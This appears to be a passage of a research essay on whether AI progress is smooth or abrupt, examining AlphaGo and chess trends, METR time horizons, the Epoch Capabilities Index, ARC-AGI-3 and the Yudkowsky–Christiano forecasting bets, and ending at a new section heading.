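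Just before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the AI researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people at DeepMind and elsewhere had said experts thought a win over a champion was a decade or more away. He knew of no rigorous survey that supported this claim. A specialist in game-playing AI had told him a year earlier that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year.

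The result also depends on which program is measured. By Christiano's figures, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, which is close to the old pace of one stone a year. Its successors departed much further from the trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. Christiano's estimate of the lead therefore rose to about ten years, even after he allowed for better hardware and inflated ratings.

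Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen in hindsight to measure Go ability in stones because that made progress look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed gap in Elo, and that his graph was from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the concern about the metric well, but the trend's starting date also matters. Brundage notes that progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, so a trend fitted only to those years would predict a later win, making the actual one look early.

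### Elo against spending

AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs). It had 15 to 20 developers, while Facebook had only one or two people working on a rival program. Brundage notes that a version of AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the gap between an amateur and a professional. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken at least four years.

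AlphaGo gained roughly 100 Elo points for each doubling of the number of GPUs. The 2017 blog post *Performance Trends in AI* also concludes that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only about linear growth in Elo. Progress therefore looks fairly smooth when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of computing power, but it jumps at AlphaGo when Elo is plotted against time, because DeepMind increased computing power much faster than earlier developers had.

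This supports Christiano's explanation but doesn't show that money alone would have been enough. Nobody had run the older programs on AlphaGo's hardware, and they might have gained less from it. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains that developers could again make effective use of more processors after a new search method in 2006, and that they began considering deep neural networks late in 2014. Better methods may have made the extra hardware worth buying. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. If so, counting new ideas would have given no more warning of the break than Elo did.

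### Beating a professional

A match reduces a difference in rating to a win or a loss. A program rated 200 points below its opponent should win about 24% of games, which gives it a 9% chance of winning a best-of-five match. At 200 points above, its chance is 91%. A program that gains 200 points a year goes from a 9% chance to a 91% chance in two years, even if its rating rises steadily.

Chess programs crossed the human range much more slowly. They gained very roughly 400 Elo points a decade from the 1960s to the 2020s. At that rate, the same change in match prospects would take about ten years. Many more people worked on chess, and they kept detailed ratings. AI Impacts found no jump in the progress of chess programs, although Deep Blue's victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was as dramatic as AlphaGo's victories.

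| Metric | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Elo over time | Fairly steady until DeepMind's programs put it years ahead of trend | Fairly steady for decades |
| Elo against computing power | Roughly linear as hardware multiplied | Roughly linear as hardware multiplied |
| Beats a leading professional | Changed from no to yes within months | Changed from no to yes in 1997, after a long approach |

Chess developers got faster hardware every year, but no single project changed the scale of the effort as much as DeepMind did in Go. Christiano's argument about crowded fields predicts this pattern. But two games are a very small sample, and chess also differs from Go in how well older search methods work.

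### A score for each purpose

A forecaster should usually begin with a continuous score, a large test and models of many sizes. Suppose a program's error rate on each step of a ten-step task has halved every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%. If that continues, the error rate next year will be 2.5%, and the share of answers with all ten steps correct will rise from 60% to 78%. Someone who had seen only the whole-answer scores of 11%, 35% and 60% might expect a larger rise. The forecaster should also plot the score against both time and computing power, because a change in spending can alter the trend over time even if the trend with computing power holds. Where models still score no better than chance, as on the exams studied by Du and colleagues, even a continuous score may not show that a gain is coming.

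For a user, the right metric is the share of whole tasks that a program completes to the required standard, after accounting for checks and repeat attempts. Partial credit matters only if a partly correct answer is useful to the user. A programmer may be able to repair code that is 90% right, but a patient can't use a prescription with one wrong digit in the dose.

A safety planner has to watch for the first system that can do serious harm, even if it usually fails. If a harmful task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on about one attempt in 1,000. But 1,000 independent attempts have a 62% chance of producing at least one success, so the planner needs to measure success over as many attempts as an attacker could make, and to use continuous scores on the separate steps as an early warning. One model failing one test is weak reassurance, because Zhao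 and colleagues found that another training run of the same size may succeed.

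## Are the straight-line trends in AI produced by the choice of tasks?

People now rely mostly on two graphs to argue that AI is improving steadily. One shows the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and the other shows an index of their scores on many benchmarks. Both combine results from many questions, so the scoring rule for any one question has little effect on the curve. The choice of questions affects it much more.

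### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known metric, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

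METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

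chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Finally, METR plots h against each model's release date on a logarithmic axis and draws a straight line through the models that set records.

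The original trend covered 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months. An exponential curve fitted those data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

At that pace, a jump equal to ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 145,000, taking a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that need more than a human career. AI Impacts' method would therefore almost never find a discontinuity on this graph.

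### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a revised set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
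| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 became about a fifth shorter, mainly because it had changed the tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says this is natural when there are no rigid criteria for selecting them. So the choice of tasks clearly affects the slope. It had less effect on the shape, since both sets of tasks gave roughly straight lines. But this is a weak test, because most of the tasks were in both sets.

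The data are weakest for the long tasks. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

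METR published a larger revision in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is evidence of how good models are at such work now, but measuring how fast they are improving at it will take several more rounds of testing.

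### Why the tasks might favour AI

METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Joel Becker of METR, who blogs as joelbkr, thinks this may help explain why the trend seemed to get steeper around 2024. Many people attribute the steeper trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets a reward for success. This training requires tasks that a computer can mark easily, as do METR's tests. Becker argues that the measured gains are real but increasingly reflect the kind of work that AI companies train models to do. A more representative set of tasks would show slower progress.

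He also suspects that some of the harder tasks suit AIs unusually well, for example because a model can check its score any number of times while it works. His remaining explanation is luck, since the graph had so few data points, though he notes that this becomes less plausible as more are added.

These worries differ from Yudkowsky's charge that gradualists pick smooth industries, because overlap between the tasks and the models' training would not make an uneven line look straight. It would make the line too steep, and a change in the amount of overlap would bend it.

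Measuring tasks by how long they take humans could also produce a bend in the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

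If models were improving steadily, their measured horizons would rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 40 for o1, released in December 2024, so the leading models crossed this range just as the trend seemed to steepen. That probably explains some of the apparent acceleration, but not all of it. The horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling time of less than four months, in a part of the scale where Fithian found no such problem.

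### Critics of the human times and the 50% standard

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR had itself listed ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, they involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few of them penalize mistakes.

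The complaint about human times is more serious for the horizons than for their rate of growth. If every human time were half what it should be, every horizon would be halved too, and the line would move down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by allowing for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in each time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

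An error that grows with task length would be worse, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one. Suppose the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the measured horizon at the end would be 8 hours and the measured doubling time would be 5.3 months.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable software. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but follow a very similar trend. It does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. This explanation is reasonable, but the trend at high reliability remains a guess.

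The 50% figure also averages over a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Do other kinds of work follow the same line?

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng extended the method to benchmarks in other fields, including science questions, maths contests, video understanding, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. They needed some data on human performance in each field, which ruled out many. In an early version, the horizon for operating a computer was about 100 times shorter than most of the others. METR reports similar exponential trends across the domains despite these gaps, and Becker found the similarity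 in rates striking.

This is the best evidence against the claim that METR happened to choose a smooth field. If progress in software were unusual, some of the other fields should have stalled or moved in leaps. But most of these benchmarks also have answers that a computer can check, so the study provides little evidence about work that needs judgment. Becker expects writing quality and research taste to improve at a similar pace from a lower level, but he presents this as a starting belief.

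OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for AI agents on tasks closer to real work, the research tasks that OpenAI's own staff give them. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

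Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the famous graphs badly mislead people about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He argues that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. At 80% success, the METR horizons he estimated from models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

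His criticism of the level is convincing, but the rate of growth depends on the success rate required. Putting OpenAI's two length bands into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, with only two points per date, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, which the 80% horizon tracks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, includes OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

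### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because models start near zero and end near the maximum. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The method comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes it out for a similar index of mathematical ability:

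chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known results at once.

Two tests can be put on the same scale if some models have taken both. For example, model A might score 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, while model B scores 95% and 50%. If a is 1 for both tests, B is about 2.9 units above A on either test. A later model that takes only the hard test can then be placed on the same scale as an old model that took only the easy one. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

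This favours smoothness in two ways. First, it straightens the S-shaped curve that a bounded test score tends to follow, which is sensible if the test causes the S shape. Second, it averages across benchmarks. If a model is 10 points above trend on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks and on trend for the others, its index rises by about one extra point. At 15 points a year, that is eight months of progress on the benchmark but less than one month on the index. As with GDP, a large jump in one component can have little effect on the total.

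But the formula contains no release dates, so nobody has stretched the scale to make progress over time look straight. Progress could have looked uneven on this scale, and to some extent it did. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in usefulness either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

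### A bend, a jump or both?

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four series and checked how well each predicted later scores. The series were the ECI, METR's horizon, Epoch AI's own mathematical index and an index based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML. On three of the four, a single straight line did worse than accelerating curves. The best fit for those three used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

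WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training, so this result fits Becker's suspicion about overlap. It is weak evidence, though, because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three metrics that did accelerate all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. They may therefore share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

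A later dispute concerns Anthropic's own version of the index. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR thought most useful.

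In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the data on public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well.

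These readings are hard to separate because a one-time jump can look like a change in slope. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's test, which fits one line before a chosen model and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Suppose a model family gains 15 points a year, plus a single five-point step halfway through the last year. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 22.5, so the ratio is 1.5 even though the underlying pace never changed. METR's ratio of 1.9 would require a larger step or a real change of pace.

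There is much less sign of either at OpenAI. Its internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. The companies' versions use different benchmarks, so the comparison is approximate.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that humans could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November it verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup.

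The score is bounded, so it could have risen this quickly even if ability grew steadily. If the S-shaped formula applies and ability rose at a constant rate from a score of 1%, the scores would be about 4% after two months, 13% after four, 38% after six and 70% after eight. Someone who looked only at March and November would see a leap. That constant rate is still very fast, and the true starting score may have been well below 1%.

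The choice of test also exaggerates the contrast. Designers of new benchmarks look for tasks that humans can do and current models cannot, so scores on a successful benchmark start near zero almost by definition. If models later solve it, their scores will usually have risen steeply. Anyone who lists such tests is therefore selecting for apparent jumps.

Companies may also have worked on the test directly. Becker distinguishes progress from pre-training, which tends to improve everything at once, from progress in later training, which companies can aim at problems they choose. A new and widely watched benchmark is an obvious target. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The setup alone added about 30 points, but it is unclear how much of the other 70 came from training aimed at the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup in the same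 month, so a discovery known only to OpenAI probably doesn't explain the high scores.

Some evidence suggests a wider jump in ability. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. Companies choose the quotations on such pages, so a separate series of measurements is more persuasive. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, one to four years ahead of that prediction. The estimate is uncertain because few of the tasks were hard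 enough for the model to fail.

It therefore seems likely that something improved abruptly and that the bounded score exaggerated how abruptly. How much of the rise came from targeted training is unknown. Scores for the models released between March and November would help, especially on environments that no company had seen. AI Impacts converted jumps in ships and bridges into years of progress at the earlier rate, but that can't be done here because the test was new in March and had no earlier trend.

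## Which side has predicted better when the metric was fixed in advance?

A forecaster who writes down the metric, the date and the number beforehand can't choose the metric after seeing which curves came out straight, as someone graphing past progress can. Hindcasts on older technologies only partly prevent this. They withhold the later data when fitting the formula, but the researchers still picked from series that already existed. Recorded forecasts leave other choices open, because people still decide which questions to bet on, where a trend should start and which old forecasts to bring up later.

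### The offer to bet

After the 2021 debate, Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He suggested AI benchmark scores up to five years ahead, the value of AI companies, and progress in technologies such as solar power and fusion. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events like AlphaGo had caught gradualists out, without stating his own predictions in advance. Christiano also wanted to guard against his own hindsight bias. He wrote that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but significantly more that looked like evidence against it.

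One of his suggestions would have tested smoothness quite directly. The two men would name ten quantities and forecast how many would have a year with four times as much change as any earlier year.

Yudkowsky replied that his story was "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while in Christiano's the world kept changing smoothly to the end. Both would forecast the next few years by extending straight-line trends where they existed, so early accuracy would not show who was right. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander agrees that the two worlds look the same until everyone is dead.

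Yudkowsky's reply is correct as far as it goes, since an outcome favours one view over another only if the two gave it different probabilities. But he had also said that a trend might either continue or break, and he had counted AlphaGo and GPT-3 against the gradualists. Christiano pointed out that a gradualist should then give any particular trend a higher chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would. If the two did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as support. That seems right. The reply protects his view of the eventual outcome from near-term evidence only if he also stops citing such evidence for it.

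Small differences in probability would have added up, though slowly. Christiano imagined questions on which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance of something crazy and he gave 5%. If nothing crazy happened on five independent questions of this kind, the result would favour Christiano by

(0.95 / 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4 to 1

One crazy event among the five would favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Christiano would have needed 18 uneventful questions in a row for the odds to favour him by more than 20 to 1.

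Yudkowsky and Christiano never assembled such a list. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano publish his own forecasts for the next five years and take credit if they came true. Christiano answered that he couldn't interpret the result without another set of forecasts to compare it with. They eventually found one question where they clearly disagreed.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that about 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said the chance was at least 16%.

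Christiano began much lower, at about 1% for a win in 2024. He then went through ten past papers and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. Gold looked unlikely on four of the papers, tough but possible on another four, and possible on the last two. He had underestimated how often solving just four problems was enough for gold, so he raised his figure to 8%.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes a bet with Yudkowsky on whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Math Olympiad would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8%. Yudkowsky put it above 16%, and Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. In a comment on a public betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he preferred the bet's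 wording to a looser one because it avoided arguments about whether an AI had been overfitted to old problems.

| Year | AI system | Score out of 42 | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Silver |
| 2025 | DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, and an OpenAI model | 35 | Gold |
| 2026 | Models from the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei | 42 | Perfect score |

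IT-Online gives the 2024 score and reports that Olympiad coordinators graded DeepMind's 2025 answers by the same criteria as students' answers. Willison (2025) notes that the DeepMind and OpenAI systems solved the same five problems that year but not the sixth. Each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky therefore won, although he also thought the event unlikely. He had given it twice Christiano's probability, so the result favours him by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's view two thirds of the weight. Christiano at first endorsed that calculation but later withdrew it as a recommendation, because neither of them had thought very carefully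 about the question. One commenter would have moved the weights by only about 5%.

Christiano also wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because he would take it as evidence that progress depends more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling. But he thought the bet was a weak test of trend extrapolation, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and of smooth progress in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving. Alexander couldn't follow how the bet connected to the larger dispute, and advised readers to update "a little" towards Yudkowsky if an AI won.

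A second forecast in the same post did better. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. He would have liked to pick the problem after seeing each year's exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. The rule chose problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2025 it chose problem 6, which both systems failed. In 2024 it chose problem 3, which DeepMind's systems also failed, but they solved problem 6, which the fewest students got right. They took far longer than the contest allows, so the attempt would not have counted anyway. Still, without the rule, people could have argued about which problem was the hardest.

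The three scores in the table also form a straight line, rising seven points a year, but they are weak evidence for gradualism. Nobody named the metric in 2021, three scores are very few, and they come from different companies using different methods. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that the 2024 systems needed two to three days, while the 2025 systems kept to the contest's 4.5-hour sessions, so a graph of solving time would show a sharp drop. The score also can't rise any further, since the 2026 result was perfect. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes it as the first perfect score by an AI.

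### Revenue from coding assistants

Codex was OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code, and it powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Christiano thought it was still not useful. He expected its revenue to rise quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might take the side of "literally anything else but that". He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. If he had to bet on a big jump in income, he said, he would choose a lightly regulated industry like this one.

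Copilot went on sale in June 2022. The table starts Christiano's forecast that year, at its upper limit, and compares it with what companies have reported since.

| Year | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $20 million | Copilot had over 1 million paying users in October, worth about $120 million a year at $10 a month |
| 2024 | $40 million | Microsoft said in July that Copilot was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been in 2018 |
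| 2025 | $80 million | Cursor and Claude Code each passed an annual rate of $1 billion by November |
| 2026 | $160 million | Claude Code alone passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion by February |

Cursor is a coding tool from Anysphere, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. An annual rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than what the company actually earns in that year. Christiano was talking about Codex in particular, and the market soon had many other products. Even so, his forecast was too low on any reasonable reading. By early 2026 a single product was earning about 16 times the forecast amount, a level his curve would have taken another four years to reach.

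### Nvidia

Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI. In September 2021 Christiano predicted that its shares would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. He was happy to use the chipmaker TSMC as the comparison, although he didn't think it was especially exposed to AI. He believed Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, and that competitors such as Google would reduce this markup. He had made the same bet with his own money the year before and lost, because his other semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%.

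He looked right in 2022, when Nvidia's shares lost about half their value and TSMC's lost a little under 40%. But by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen more than eightfold since the conversation, and TSMC's only about two and a half times. Nvidia also kept its markup. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 and 71% in the one that ended in January 2026. Over the same period its yearly revenue grew from $26.9 billion to $215.9 billion.

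Christiano's forecast missed, but Yudkowsky gets no credit for that because he made no forecast and warned that comparing two shares is very noisy. The miss is some evidence against the view that rivals in the industry quickly close any gap. Yudkowsky had asked how Nvidia could keep such a lead if that view was right. Christiano answered that the lead had not yet been worth enough to attract much competition, but it has become very valuable since then.

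In the same conversation, Christiano made a larger prediction, that investment in AI would keep growing rapidly, and he thought Yudkowsky was underconfident about this. Nvidia's sales are good evidence that Christiano was right. The growth he predicted is also a large part of why his bet against Nvidia failed.

### Trends that people extended in 2025

Extrapolations of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, are easier to score because they started from a published trend line. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. Forecasters who used only models from 2024 onwards estimated a doubling time of about four months.

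Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Starting from that point, the long-run trend, which doubles every seven months, predicts 2.4 hours for November 2025 and 3.3 hours for February 2026. The recent trend, which doubles every four months, predicts 4.8 and 8 hours. METR estimated 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The long-run trend was clearly too slow. The recent trend was close in November, and its prediction of 8 hours for February is well inside the uncertainty range.

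This is a respectable result for straight lines on a logarithmic axis, but it shows how much freedom forecasters still have after the metric is settled. If two people had used the same graph in the spring of 2025 but started their lines in different years, their forecasts for a year later could have differed by a factor of 2.4. METR also changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the metric did not stay completely fixed.

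The more recent extrapolation, which covered tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning, failed within months because GPT-6 Astra was roughly one to four years ahead of it.

### Too slow or too smooth?

Most of these forecasts erred in the same direction, because AI improved or spread faster than expected. That alone is no evidence of jumps. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of D months and the true doubling time is a shorter d, then after t months progress will be ahead of the forecast by

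lead = t × (D/d − 1)

With D = 7 and d = 4, the lead is about seven months by month 9 and nine months by month 12. It widens steadily even though the true curve has no break. But a one-off jump creates the whole lead at once, and the lead then stays the same if the old rate returns.

The time horizon was about 8 months ahead of the seven-month line in November 2025 and about 13 months ahead the following February. That forecast seems to have been wrong more about the rate of progress than about its smoothness. But the uncertainty range for the second figure is 4 to 30 months, so there could easily have been a jump of several months that the data can't show. The forecast for tasks without written reasoning seems to have been wrong more about smoothness, because actual progress got at least a year ahead of it within a few months, though that estimate is also rough.

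Christiano's coding forecast was wrong about both the starting level of revenue and its growth rate. Revenue was already about two and a half years ahead of his curve in 2023, and the lead grew to about four years because revenue then rose much faster than he expected. The leading product's revenue grew nearly fourfold a year, from Copilot's $120 million in October 2023 to Claude Code's $2.5 billion in February 2026. Claude Code reached an annual rate of $1 billion about six months after its public release. That is a large jump for one product, but Cursor was already at $500 million within weeks of that release, so the industry as a whole did not start from zero. The published figures are too patchy to show whether total revenue rose evenly.

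For the Olympiad, the two kinds of error can't be separated. Christiano had no trend to extend in 2021, so the gold medal could not break one. He had given silver or bronze perhaps a 20% chance, a good deal higher than gold, and an AI did reach silver standard a year before gold. It is fair to conclude that he expected AI to be worse at mathematics in 2025 than it was, but the bet did not measure how suddenly it improved.

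### How much a few forecasts can show

Among the forecasts with clear outcomes, Christiano missed badly on coding revenue and Nvidia but was right about the hardest Olympiad problem and the growth of investment. Yudkowsky scored better on the Olympiad bet, the only question where both gave a probability, by one bit of log score. On other questions he mostly declined to give numbers, which made it hard for him to be wrong.

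The three misses are also closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because a faster AI boom than Christiano expected would be enough to produce them all. They are most relevant to how soon powerful AI would arrive. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's timelines were generally too short, and so far that criticism has held up less well than his case for smooth progress.

People remember forecasts selectively, much as advocates choose graphs selectively. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 8% to each of a dozen events should expect about one to happen, and people will talk about that one. The Olympiad question was also selected, since it was the disagreement the two men happened to find. They also looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could take a comparable risk, but found none that would resolve before the end of the world. They recorded no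 forecasts for solar panels, fusion or wind power, although Christiano had offered to bet on technologies like these too.

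## How can selection of smooth metrics be tested?

Recorded forecasts accumulate slowly, and the people who make them still choose the questions. The history of technology offers far more data, but researchers would have to choose cases and metrics without favoring smooth ones. Pollsters handle a similar problem by drawing people at random from a list, fixing the questions beforehand and reporting how many people didn't answer. Researchers could study technologies in much the same way.

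### Drawing technologies at random

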